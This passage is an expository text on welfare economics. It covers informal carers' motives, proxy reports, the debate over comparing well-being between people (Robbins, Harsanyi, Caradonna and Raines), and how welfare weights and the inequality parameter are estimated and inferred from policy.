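| She cares only out of concern for her father | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| She would also feel guilty if she stopped | 10 | 20 | 6 | 0.2 |
| She also expects to inherit the house if she stays | 10 | 20 | 8 | 0.1 |
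| She has no job she could go to | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Nobody else could look after him | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0.2 |

An economist who assumed that the first row applied to all five daughters would conclude that they were equally devoted. The mistake matters if an office treats long hours as a sign that a carer is content and gives her lower priority for help. The daughter with no job to go to might stop providing care as soon as someone offered her one.

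The model also assumes that the father's well-being and the daughter's are measured in comparable units. If we doubled all the numbers on his scale, *b* would double and *λ* would halve, even though neither of them had changed. So we can't tell from her hours of care alone that she values his well-being half as much as her own.

There is good evidence that having no alternative affects who gives care. Costa‐Font and Vilaplana‐Prieto found that being an only child raised the probability of being a carer by 14 percentage points, while each sister lowered it by 10. These differences presumably reflect who else could help, rather than how much people love their parents. *Work and well-being of informal caregivers in Europe* found that, across thirteen countries, caring made people less likely to have a job only where there were few formal alternatives. It would be a mistake to read a carer's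 decision to leave work in those countries as a pure preference for caring.

To separate the motives, researchers need something that changes only one of them. If the daughter sharply cut her hours of care when a new day centre opened, a lack of alternatives was probably part of why she had been providing so many. But someone who cared only out of concern for her father might also cut her hours if he was happy there. Comparing the children of rich and poor parents might reveal the effect of an expected inheritance, but rich parents can also buy more help.

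In *Monetary Valuation of Informal Care Based on Carers’ and Noncarers’ Preferences*, Garrido-García, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues asked carers directly what payment they would need for an extra hour of care. On average, carers needed €5.20 to care for their own relative and €6.40 to care for an imaginary person. The difference could reflect love or a sense of duty, but more than half of the carers gave the same figure for both.

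Even a reliable estimate of *λ* would not settle how to count the daughter's concern for her father. Suppose a treatment relieves his pain, and she is willing to pay for it because she wants him to feel better. An official who adds her willingness to pay to the father's own gain may count his relief twice. But if the treatment also eases her worry, that is a separate benefit and belongs in the total.

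### When the carer answers for someone else

All the methods so far measure care from the daughter's side, but Household C has a second member, her father. If he can't answer questions, perhaps because of a stroke, an interviewer may ask her how satisfied he is. Researchers call this a proxy report.

Urwin, Lau and colleagues found in *The extent and predictors of discrepancy between provider and recipient reports* (2021) that carers and the people they look after don't always agree even about the care itself. Both people can observe washing and dressing, but a daughter has to guess at her father's satisfaction from his behaviour, so her answer about it is likely to be less reliable. She may rate his life lower when she is exhausted, or imagine how she would feel in his place and overlook how far he has adapted.

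A carer's answer also depends on how the question is worded. She gives her own judgment when asked "How good is your father's life?", but predicts her father's when asked "What would your father say if he could answer?" She might answer 3 to the first and 6 to the second without contradicting herself. A number in a data file could be either, and which one to use depends on the account of well-being. An objective list theorist might want her judgment, while someone who defers to people's own views would want her prediction.

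The problem is most serious when the two people's interests conflict. Suppose the welfare office pays for the father to spend his days at a centre he dislikes. The daughter's satisfaction rises from 4 to 5 and his falls from 6 to 5. The scheme gains one WELLBY a year if the office counts only her answer, and nothing if it counts both. She may not notice his unhappiness, or may be reluctant to report it when his time at the centre is the only rest she gets.

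The office could get some independent evidence by asking a nurse or another relative, or by recording how the father sleeps, eats and behaves on the days he attends. It would be reassuring if several people agreed, but they could all be making the same mistake, such as assuming that a man who can't speak must be miserable.

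## Comparing one person's well-being with another's

If the day centre raises the daughter's satisfaction by one point and lowers her father's by one, the gain and the loss cancel out only if a point represents the same change in well-being for both. Even if a nurse confirmed both scores, we would not know whether it does. Comparisons based on spending, choices or hours of care need a similar assumption. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether such an assumption can ever be a matter of fact.

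### Robbins's objection

At that time, many English economists thought that economics itself justified taxing the rich to help the poor. They started from the law of diminishing marginal utility, which holds that each extra pound is worth less to a person than the one before. They concluded that a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from the rich to the poor raises total utility as long as production doesn't fall.

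Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics, attacked this argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. Robbins (1932) accepted the law for one person's pounds but rejected using it to compare two people. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied and neither can look into the other's mind to check.

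He also imagined a man who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could call this claim hateful and warn that it leads to civil strife, but Robbins thought we could not show that it was false, any more than we could prove our own assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. He regarded that assumption as a convention, like the legal convention that people in similar situations are equally responsible for what they do.

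Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* shows from Robbins's 1938 article that he only wanted economists to state openly their assumption that people have equal capacity for satisfaction. Instead of "this tax raises social welfare", they should say "if people have equal capacity for satisfaction, this tax raises social welfare". Observation can test much of the claim about the tax, but it can't verify the assumption. Many later writers wrongly took Robbins to mean that comparisons are meaningless and economists should stop making them. In the 1938 article he described himself as a provisional utilitarian, and said that political calculations that don't treat people as equal are in most cases "morally revolting".

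According to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, most of the early reaction to Robbins in academic journals was negative, and many critics doubted that economics could or should do without value judgments. The profession moved towards his position anyway. From 1939, John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, who had both belonged to his circle in London, led an attempt to rebuild welfare economics without comparisons between people.

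### Why choices leave the question open

Suppose a clinic has one free appointment. It would raise Ida's utility from 2 to 5 or Omar's from 4 to 6, so it does more good if Ida gets it. Now halve all of Ida's numbers, so that the appointment takes her from 1 to 2.5. She still ranks every basket of goods and every gamble as before, so her choices don't change. But her gain is now 1.5, which is smaller than Omar's gain of 2.

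Even a complete record of her choices couldn't show which set of numbers is right. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes this point about the strength of preferences in general. Any method of comparison therefore has to use more than ordinary choices. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, observe that the best-known proposals implicitly assume this, since they add either an impartial observer or people's choices under risk.

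### Imagining being someone else

Kenneth Arrow discussed judgments of "extended sympathy", such as the judgment that it is better to be Ida in her situation than Omar in his. Most people are willing to make some of these judgments. If an observer could rank every combination of person and situation, we could compare everyone's level of well-being. The economist John Harsanyi described an observer who chooses between societies while imagining an equal chance of being each member. This observer has to weigh a gain to one person against a loss to another, so the method would also compare units of well-being.

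Comparing two people's well-being becomes difficult when their tastes differ. Suppose Ida is at the opera and Omar is at a football match, and each loves what they are watching. If an observer imagines both evenings with her own tastes, she learns only which one she would enjoy more. If she instead imagines the opera with Ida's tastes and the match with Omar's, she can see that each is doing what they like, but she has no third set of tastes with which to judge who is better off.

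Defenders of extended sympathy reply that psychology could make these comparisons possible, because people's tastes have causes that an observer could learn. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, answered that psychological laws would explain why Ida likes opera but would not put her satisfied preference and Omar's on a common scale. He added that someone might prefer to be Ida because she is noble, which has nothing to do with who is better off. And if someone prefers to be Ida because they think she is better off, the preference depends on that belief and so can't be the basis for it.

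This objection seems right. Extended sympathy describes how people make comparisons, but it gives no independent reason to trust those comparisons. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, similarly finds newer models no better than Harsanyi's at comparing the strength of people's preferences.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Choices between gambles can show the relative size of the steps within one person's ranking. Suppose Ida likes a house most and a hostel bed least, and finds a small flat exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the house and a 30 percent chance of the hostel. If the house is given a value of 1 and the hostel 0, the flat has a value of 0.7. Economists call these values von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A person who always picks the gamble with the highest average utility follows expected utility theory.

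In 1955, Harsanyi proved a theorem about a society whose members all follow this theory. If the society's own ranking of gambles also follows it, and the society prefers whatever all its members prefer, then it must rank options by a weighted sum:

*W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ*

This is surprising because none of the assumptions mentions adding. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double Ida's utilities and halve her weight, *W* doesn't change. So when a planner gives Ida's utilities a large weight, we can't tell whether the planner thinks she gains more than other people or that her gains matter more. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds conditions to determine the weights.

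Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the deeper objection that *U* may not measure well-being at all. Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100, and Ida and Omar are both cautious, with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities equal to the square roots of their well-being. Each then finds a guaranteed 25 as good as an even chance of 0 or 100, because √25 is 5, halfway between √0 and √100.

| Outcome | Ida's well-being | Omar's well-being | Total well-being | Sum of square roots |
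|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| Unequal | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

A planner who follows Harsanyi's formula with equal weights is indifferent between the two outcomes, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being thinks the second is twice as good. They disagree because the numbers in Harsanyi's sum partly reflect how people feel about risk. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that we have no better cardinal measure of well-being than the one we get from people's choices between gambles. They may be right, but then the theorem rests on a definition of well-being that a critic is free to reject.

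Peter Diamond questioned the assumption that society's ranking should follow expected utility theory. Suppose there is one prize, and giving it to Ida is exactly as good as giving it to Omar. On Harsanyi's assumptions, tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ida, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

### Giving everyone the same range

A simple way to fix the weights is to score each person's best option as 1 and worst option as 0. This zero-one rule treats a move from worst to best as equally large for everyone. Economists use the term "relative utilitarianism" for adding up everyone's scores on this scale.

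When each person's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the outcome can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose a town is choosing between a pool and a library. Ida gives the pool 10 and the library 0, and Omar gives the pool 0 and the library 10. After rescaling, each option totals 1. Now someone adds a rubbish dump to the list, and Ida gives it −30 and Omar −10. Rescaling with the dump included raises Ida's score for the library to 0.75 and Omar's score for the pool to only 0.5, so the library wins by 1.75 to 1.5.

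| Option | Ida, rescaled | Omar, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Library | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Dump | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dump breaks the tie in favour of the library, although each of them ranks the dump last. If Omar had been the one who hated it more, the pool would have won. Arrow noticed this problem in 1951. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, avoid it by setting the scale only from options that can't be improved on for one person without making someone else worse off. Adding the dump then changes nothing, though adding a third option that meets this condition still could.

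Hausman used a different version of the rule, in which the scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, regardless of what is on the current list. He argued that anyone who equates well-being with satisfied preferences must accept this version. On that view, a person at the bottom of their own ranking has no satisfied preferences. To say that Ida is worse off at the bottom of her ranking than Omar is at the bottom of his, we would need another idea of well-being, such as how miserable each of them feels. So everyone at the bottom must be equally badly off, and by the same reasoning everyone at the top must be equally well off.

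The argument also needs numbers for the places between the top and the bottom. If all we have is an order, we can identify the two ends, but we can't say how far up any place between them is. Counting the options below someone doesn't help, because we can always change the count by splitting one option into several.

Hausman did not recommend the rule. Suppose Ida and Omar lead identical lives, but Ida can imagine far greater happiness than Omar can. Her life is further from the top of her scale, so under the rule she counts as worse off just because she has a better imagination. Hausman thought such results unacceptable and concluded that well-being can't consist in satisfied preferences.

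Weintraub, in a critical note with the same title, replied that he had not shown the zero-one rule to be the only possible method. She added that if a theory of well-being must be rejected whenever it doesn't allow acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories may have to be rejected too. Her second reply has some force, because hedonists also struggle to compare people, and few of them would think this refutes hedonism.

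### Money as the scale

Equivalent income, which ranked Omar below Ida because of his back pain, compares people's well-being in pounds. It assumes that two people in full health with the same income are equally well off. If Omar would be gloomy even without the pain and Ida is always cheerful, that assumption looks false to anyone who thinks well-being is a feeling.

One defence is that public policy should address people's circumstances, not their temperaments. This is a reasonable view about fairness, but it makes the comparison an ethical judgment, as Robbins said such comparisons were.

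Even people who base well-being on preferences disagree about how to compare it. Suppose Isaac and Jules have the same income and health, and rank all possible lives in the same order, but Isaac is much more cautious about gambles. Adler and Decancq explain that equivalent income treats the two as equally well off. The main rival approach uses people's preferences between gambles, so it can assign Isaac and Jules different levels of well-being.

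Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber defended another proposal, under which an extra pound adds the same utility to everyone at the poverty line. The value of an extra pound can still fall faster for some people than for others as their incomes rise. But at the poverty line, someone with an expensive disability may gain much more from that pound than a healthy person on the same income, and the rule doesn't allow for this.

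### What people have in common

In everyday life, we compare people's well-being by assuming that their minds work roughly as ours do. If Ida and Omar break the same bone and both cry out, the simplest explanation is that they feel similar pain. Nobody can check this directly, but scientists accept many explanations involving things they can't observe directly.

This is a fair reply to the example of the two castes. If members of both castes have similar nervous systems and behave in similar ways when hungry or hurt, a tenfold difference in satisfaction would need a cause, and the man in the example offers none. So the evidence counts against him, though it is weaker than the kind of test that settles what A prefers.

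The comparisons people make between their own earlier and later selves give some further support for comparing well-being between people. A woman may say that she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager, or pay for therapy because she expects to be happier afterwards. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that she is comparing two rather different minds, and that people who can do this can probably make some comparisons with others too. One could object that she remembers being a teenager but has never been another person. Pivato allows for this by assuming that people can accurately judge only those whose psychology is close to their own, and then linking many of these local comparisons together.

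None of this gives us a precise unit. In the nineteenth century, Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest improvement in happiness that a person can notice as the unit. But if Ida notices finer differences than Omar does, the same improvement may count as ten steps for her and five for him, and it isn't clear that she gains twice as much. Survey researchers face a related problem when respondents use the same scale differently. Shared psychology is good evidence that a starving person gains more from a meal than a well-fed one does, but much weaker evidence about which of two tired carers is slightly worse off.

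### Comparing only the clear cases

If we can't compare people's well-being at all, we have to treat all outcomes as equally good if they can't be improved for one person without harming another. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) looks for a compromise between this view and the view that precise comparisons are possible. Sen proposed a similar compromise in 1970. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without knowing exactly how to compare Nero's well-being with anyone else's.

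Sen's method uses a range of weights. For example, we might know only that one unit on Ida's scale is worth between half a unit and two units on Omar's.

| Policy | Ida | Omar | Net gain in Omar's units | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +10 | −4 | Between +1 and +16 | Better than doing nothing |
| Second | +10 | −8 | Between −3 and +12 | No ranking |

If Nero gained 1,000 units of well-being from the burning of Rome and a million Romans lost one unit each, the fire did more good than harm only if each of his units counts for more than 1,000 of theirs. Anyone who rejects such an extreme weight can condemn the fire.

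Pivato applies the same idea to levels of well-being. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any account of well-being. If their circumstances are similar, there may be no answer to who is better off. He argues that rough comparisons are enough for many decisions, such as whether to spend public money on disaster relief or to move wealth from the extremely rich to the very poor.

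Ranking households only when two measures agree isn't always enough for a welfare office. On the modified OECD scale, household A has the least to spend and household C the most, but A reports the highest life satisfaction and C the lowest, with B in between on both measures. The office could not rank any two of these households, yet it would still have one transfer to make. The lack of a ranking accurately reflects the disagreement between the measures, but the office would have to choose by some other rule, such as a lottery or an ethical judgment about which measure matters more.

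### A common unit

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define when two people's utilities are in the same unit. They look for a single way of changing outcomes that raises everyone's utility by the same amount. The change must be describable without mentioning anyone's preferences, such as adding a loaf of bread to a basket or increasing everything in it by 1 percent.

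Let *φₜ*(*x*) be the outcome *x* after adding *t* units of the change. A group's utilities are comparable if, for every person *s* and every outcome where the change is possible,

*uˢ*(*φₜ*(*x*)) = *uˢ*(*x*) + *t*

For example, suppose everyone's utility is the number of loaves in their basket plus the value they personally place on its other contents. Three more loaves then add 3 to everyone's utility, however much people disagree about the other contents, so a gain of 3 is as good as three more loaves for each of them. If two people had the same preferences but one person's numbers were the squares of the other's, no change could raise both by equal amounts, so their numbers would not be comparable.

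Some groups have no common unit, whatever numbers we choose. For example, if everything Ida likes is bad for Omar, nothing can benefit them both, let alone equally. With enough information about people's preferences, we could therefore find out that a group has no common unit.

For section one's result about sums, an analyst had to assume that gains are comparable between people. Caradonna and Raines replace that assumption with their definition. They prove that a planner with comparable utilities must add them up if the planner uses only the information the common unit provides and accepts conditions like those of d'Aspremont and Gevers.

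Many groups have several common units, and the choice among them can change the social ranking. Caradonna and Raines show that, for gambles over sums of money, some familiar rules differ only in the unit they use.

- Moving a fixed amount of probability between prizes, in a way everyone likes, gives a weighted sum like Harsanyi's. The weights depend on which prizes the analyst picks.
- Moving it from the worst prize to the best gives the zero-one rule.
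- Multiplying the chance of every prize except the worst by the same factor gives the Nash rule, which multiplies people's gains over the worst prize together.

If people's preferences are varied enough, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones available. This somewhat weakens the objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are an arbitrary choice, since most other ways of assigning numbers to preferences have no common unit. But it gives a planner no way to choose among the remaining units.

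Caradonna and Raines state that they are not measuring feelings. A common unit justifies a planner treating two people's numbers as amounts of the same thing. But someone who believed that Ida gets ten times as much joy from a loaf as Omar does could accept every theorem and still deny that the sum of those numbers measures total well-being.

### Two taxes that raise the same revenue

The choice of unit can decide which of two policies looks better. In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples, a government can tax either of two goods, which we can call food and fuel. Each initially costs 1 per unit. Household 3 has an income of 2, and the other two households have 1 each. The food tax raises the price of food by 10/23, and the fuel tax raises that of fuel by 10/17. Together the households buy 2.3 units of food and 1.7 of fuel, so each tax raises 1 unit of revenue. These figures leave out changes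 in what people buy, so they are accurate only for small taxes, but shrinking both taxes by the same proportion would not change which one looks better.

One common unit for these households is a proportional increase in everything they consume. In this unit, a household's loss is the price rise multiplied by the share of its budget spent on the taxed good. The alternative is to add up the households' money-metric utilities, for which Caradonna and Raines use reference prices of 2 for food and 1 for fuel.

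| Household | Share spent on food | Common unit: food tax | Common unit: fuel tax | Money metric: food tax | Money metric: fuel tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.087 | 0.471 | 0.097 | 0.523 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.217 | 0.294 | 0.290 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.348 | 0.118 | 1.159 | 0.392 |
| Total loss | | 15/23 (0.65) | 15/17 (0.88) | 1.55 | 1.31 |

The food tax is better than the fuel tax in the common unit but worse in the money metrics, mainly because of household 3, which is the richest and spends the most on food. In the common unit, losing 1 percent of consumption counts the same for every household, so a pound taken from household 3 counts half as much as a pound taken from either of the others. In the money metrics, a pound taken from household 3 counts more than one taken from the others, because food is expensive at the reference prices and a household that likes food needs more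 money at those prices to keep its standard of living.

The money metrics do not share a common unit. For any small change to a basket with one unit of food and one of fuel, six times the change in household 1's money metric, minus nine times household 2's, plus four times household 3's, equals zero. If a change raised all three by the same amount *t*, the total would be 6*t* − 9*t* + 4*t* = *t*, so *t* would have to be zero. Paul Samuelson warned against adding money metrics in 1974, calling it a "perversion". The ranking of the taxes also depends on the reference prices. If we swap them, so that fuel costs 2 and food costs 1, the losses become 1.21 and 1.44 and the food tax looks better.

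This doesn't prove that the government should choose the food tax, because the same households have other common units. One of them, which Caradonna and Raines do not discuss but which fits their definition, is an equal increase in the square root of the amount of fuel. In that unit, the food tax causes a loss of 0.75 and the fuel tax a loss of 0.66, so the fuel tax is the better choice. The example is a good reason not to add up money metrics as if they were amounts of well-being. But to choose between the taxes, the government needs a reason to prefer one common unit, and Caradonna and Raines accept that this takes further economic or ethical argument.

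### Inferring a planner's comparisons

If the planner simply adds up people's weighted utilities, Harsanyi's weights can't be separated from the utilities. Mononen (2025), in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, proved that they can often be separated when the planner uses a different rule.

Suppose a planner cares only about whoever is worst off, and Ida starts out worse off than Omar. If we keep improving Ida's situation and leave Omar's alone, the planner ranks each step as better than the last until Omar becomes the worst off. After that, further improvements for Ida make no difference to the ranking. The point where this happens shows which of Ida's situations the planner considers equal to Omar's. A planner who simply adds up people's well-being has no such turning point, because every improvement for Ida raises the total.

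Mononen's result covers a wider family of rules, in which the planner calculates society's average well-being under several sets of weights and uses the lowest average. The family includes every mixture of the ordinary average and the well-being of the worst off. For every mixture except the pure average, both the weights and the way the planner compares people's well-being can be worked out from the planner's ranking of gambles. Mononen still assumes that each member of society follows expected utility theory. In addition, no real government has published a complete and consistent ranking of gambles.

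With enough data, an auditor might use this method to find out how a welfare office compares its applicants in practice. The method would not show whether those comparisons are correct. If officials believed that one caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from money as another, the method would reveal that belief without showing that it was false.

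## Deciding how much a gain to each person counts

Suppose the welfare office has settled on a way to compare its applicants, and can spend £100 on either a poor household or a richer one. Most people think the £100 does more good in the poor household. Economists express the size of this difference by giving each person a welfare weight, which is how much one extra unit of money to that person counts in the total.

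### The standard formula

The usual weight for a person with income *y* is

*weight = (reference income / y)^η*

The reference income is often the national median, so that a person on the median has a weight of 1. The inequality parameter, *η*, sets how fast the weight falls as income rises. (Economists also use *η* for a resource share, which has nothing to do with this.)

| Income | *η* = 0 | *η* = 1 | *η* = 1.3 | *η* = 2 |
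|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the reference | 1 | 3 | 4.2 | 9 |
| Half the reference | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Twice the reference | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose a scheme gives £100 to people on a third of the median income and costs people on the median £300. Adding up the pounds gives a loss of £200. At *η* = 1 the scheme breaks even, and at 1.3 it produces a weighted gain of £117. Adding up the pounds is also a choice of weights, because it gives everybody a weight of 1.

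The formula is accurate only for small gains. At *η* = 1, if someone's income doubles, the last pound they gain counts half as much as the first, so applying the starting weight to the whole sum overstates the benefit. Very low incomes also produce enormous weights. At *η* = 2, a person who reports 1 percent of the reference income has a weight of 10,000, even if the report is a mistake.

The choice of equivalence scale can matter more than the choice of *η*. If we treat the three households' spending as income and divide it by headcount, a pound to household B counts 2.15 times as much as a pound to household A at *η* = 1.3. If we use the modified OECD scale instead, a pound to A counts slightly more.

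### Two reasons to favour the poor

One reason for such weights is falling marginal utility, meaning that an extra pound adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's. A utilitarian accepts only this reason.

The other reason is extra concern for the worse off. Philosophers called prioritarians think the same gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. They weight a pound given to someone by multiplying the well-being it adds by how much a unit of that person's well-being counts.

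Suppose the formula gives the first number with an exponent of 1.26 and the second with an exponent of 0.5. For someone on a third of the reference income, the pound adds 4.0 times as much well-being as it would at the reference income, and each unit of that well-being counts 1.7 times as much. The weight is therefore 6.9, the same as the formula gives with the two exponents added together.

Evidence about how well-being rises with income can establish only the first exponent. Even with a perfect estimate of it, an official would have to decide whether to add 0.5, 2 or nothing for priority.

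Some other evidence combines the two reasons. Researchers sometimes ask people how much money they would allow to be lost in a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one. If the richer person is twice as rich, then according to the *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a loss of up to 50 percent is justified when *η* is 1, 58 percent when it is 1.25 and 75 percent when it is 2. Someone might accept a loss of 75 percent because they think the poorer person gains far more from each pound, or because they care more about the poorer person's gains. An office that took *η* from such answers and then added extra priority for the poor would count this extra concern for the poor twice.

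The two reasons also have different implications when an office measures benefits in well-being instead of money. Falling marginal utility is no reason to weight the £13,000 value of a WELLBY by income, because the rise in satisfaction already measures what the person gained. A prioritarian could still give more weight to a one-point rise for the daughter in household C, whose satisfaction is 4, than to the same rise for the retired woman in household A, whose satisfaction is 7.

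### Estimating the inequality parameter

Surveys of life satisfaction provide the most direct evidence on falling marginal utility. At *η* = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If going from £20,000 to £40,000 adds less well-being than going from £10,000 to £20,000, then *η* is above 1.

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The marginal utility of income*, estimated the value from six surveys of happiness or life satisfaction, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Their estimates ranged only from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26. At that value, the second doubling adds about 84 percent as much as the first.

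The six surveys agree closely, but they could all share the same error, because the method depends on how people use the scale and how its steps are spaced. If the steps near the top represent larger gains than those near the bottom, the scores overstate how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as income rises, and the true *η* is lower. Layard and colleagues found some evidence of this, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only to 1.24.

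A second method estimates *η* from choices under risk. Suppose someone faces an even chance of an income of £10,000 or £40,000. A person who maximises expected utility with *η* = 1 would find a guaranteed £20,000 just as good. With *η* = 2.19, they would accept a guaranteed income of about £15,400 instead. Ben Groom and David Maddison estimated the 2.19 figure in 2019 from how much insurance people in the UK buy.

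People also buy insurance because a lender requires it or because they misjudge the risk. Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi's theorem applies here too, because how much a person dislikes gambling with their income may not show how fast their well-being rises with income.

Groom and Maddison also used tax schedules. They assumed that the government wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. If *T* is the tax on an income of *y*, this implies

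*η* = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − *T*/*y*)

where the marginal rate is the tax on the last pound earned. If someone pays 25 percent of their income in tax and 35 percent on the last pound, *η* is about 1.5. If everyone paid the same percentage, it would be 1. The UK's recent tax schedule gave 1.515, and schedules from 1949 to 2010 gave about 1.57.

Tax schedules at least reflect public decisions about how to treat people on different incomes. But governments also set taxes to raise revenue, limit avoidance and win elections, and few have said they want equal sacrifice. A utilitarian government wouldn't want it, because if taxes didn't affect earnings, it would keep taxing the richest until everyone had the same marginal utility.

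The table gives the main UK estimates collected in the review's annexes, including one based on how households shift spending between years when interest rates change. The last column shows the weight each estimate would give a person on a third of the reference income.

| Evidence | *η* | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (British panel survey) | 1.32 | 4.3 |
| Current tax schedule | 1.515 | 5.3 |
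| Saving and spending over time | 1.584 | 5.7 |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 11.1 |

Groom and Maddison combined their UK estimates and got 1.53, with a margin of error from about 1.44 to 1.61. They could not reject the hypothesis that every method was estimating the same number. This is weak support for combining the estimates, because imprecise estimates of different things can also pass such a test. The narrow margin accounts for chance errors in each estimate, but not for the possibility that insurance and taxes are poor evidence about well-being.

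### Reading weights from existing policy

A common objection to welfare weights is that they can justify wasteful schemes. The scheme that gives poor people £100 at a cost of £300 to people on the median passes at *η* = 1.3. But if the government could give poor people the same £100 through the tax system at a cost of £150, it would do better to change taxes instead.

In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020), Nathaniel Hendren weights gains to people at each income by what it costs the government to make them £1 better off through the tax system. That cost includes any change in tax revenue because they work more or less. Suppose giving a poor person £1 costs £1.20, because some recipients then earn less and pay less tax, while a £1 tax cut for a rich person costs only £0.80, because the person earns more and pays tax on the extra. The weights are then 1.20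 and 0.80, so a pound to the poor person counts 1.5 times as much. Hendren used US tax returns to estimate that a dollar to the poor should count about 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich.

These weights have two different uses. One is to test efficiency by showing whether a scheme helps the poor more cheaply than taxes could. The analyst can run this test without deciding how much the poor matter. It is most useful when the government would change taxes if it rejected the scheme. If the government rejects the scheme and leaves taxes alone, poor households get no help from either.

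The weights can also be evidence of the government's values. A government that valued a poor person's pound at more than 1.5 times a rich person's would gain by taxing the rich more. So if it thinks its taxes are already right, it must value the poor person's pound at exactly 1.5 times the rich person's. Economists call this the inverse-optimum method because it works back from the policy to the goals that would make that policy best.

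But taxes also reflect political power. If rich donors persuade a government to cut the top rate, anyone using the method would conclude that the government now values the rich more, and an official who used the new weights would favour the rich in other decisions too. Bas Jacobs, Egbert Jongen and Floris Zoutman applied the method to Dutch parties' election plans in *Revealed Social Preferences of Dutch Political Parties* (2017). Every party, including those on the left, gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor. Competition for middle-income voters explains this better than a shared belief that their needs are greater.

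### What a targeting rule implies

In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight worked back from a list of recipients. They studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school and had health checks. The government first introduced it in randomly chosen villages, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained.

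A programme may put a household near the front of the queue because the household would benefit more, or because its benefits count for more. To separate these reasons, the researchers

1. used machine learning to predict each household's gains from the programme, in outcomes such as consumption, schooling and health;
2. compared the predicted gains with the order in which the programme ranked households;
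3. found the weights on households and on outcomes that would best explain the ranking.

PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, but the implied weight on them was lower than on other households. They gained more from the programme, and their extra priority was too small to match the extra gain. For example, if indigenous households gained 50 percent more than others and the programme gave them only 20 percent more priority, the implied weight on them would be 1.2/1.5, or 0.8.

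The implied weights don't necessarily mean that officials cared less about indigenous families. They designed the rule before anyone had measured the gains, and may have assumed that every poor household would gain equally. The method is better suited to checking a rule than to judging the people who wrote it. Once officials know the weights, they can decide whether to defend them or change the rule.

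### Weights that depend on more than income

Many people think two people with the same income can have different claims to help. One person may earn £20,000 because a factory closed and another because they prefer a short working week. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed a way to include such views when evaluating taxes. An analyst gives each person a weight that can depend on anything relevant to fairness, such as whether their income came from luck or how much tax they already pay. A small tax reform counts as an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses.

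This approach fits how people argue about taxes and works with the standard formulas for setting them. But it judges only small changes to a tax system and doesn't start from a ranking of whole systems. Itai Sher proved in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2024) that these judgments still imply comparisons between whole systems, and that those comparisons contradict one another unless the weights have the structure a utilitarian's would have.

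An invented example, simpler than Sher's proof, shows how this can happen. Ann and Ben do the same job, and officials think Ann's claim is stronger when Ben has more. They give Ann a weight of 2 when Ben has 2,100 and a weight of 1 when he has 2,000. They always give Ben and a third person, Cara, a weight of 1.

| Step | Ann | Ben | Cara | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,900 | 2,100 | 2,000 | |
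| Take 150 from Cara, of which 100 reaches Ann | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,850 | +50 |
| Move 100 from Ben to Cara | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,950 | 0 |
| Move 100 from Ann to Cara | 1,900 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 0 |
| Move 100 from Cara to Ben | 1,900 | 2,100 | 1,950 | 0 |

The officials think the first step is an improvement and the others make things no worse. Yet at the end Ann and Ben have what they started with and Cara has lost 50. Officials using a social welfare function could never approve this sequence, because the function gives each outcome a fixed place in one ranking.

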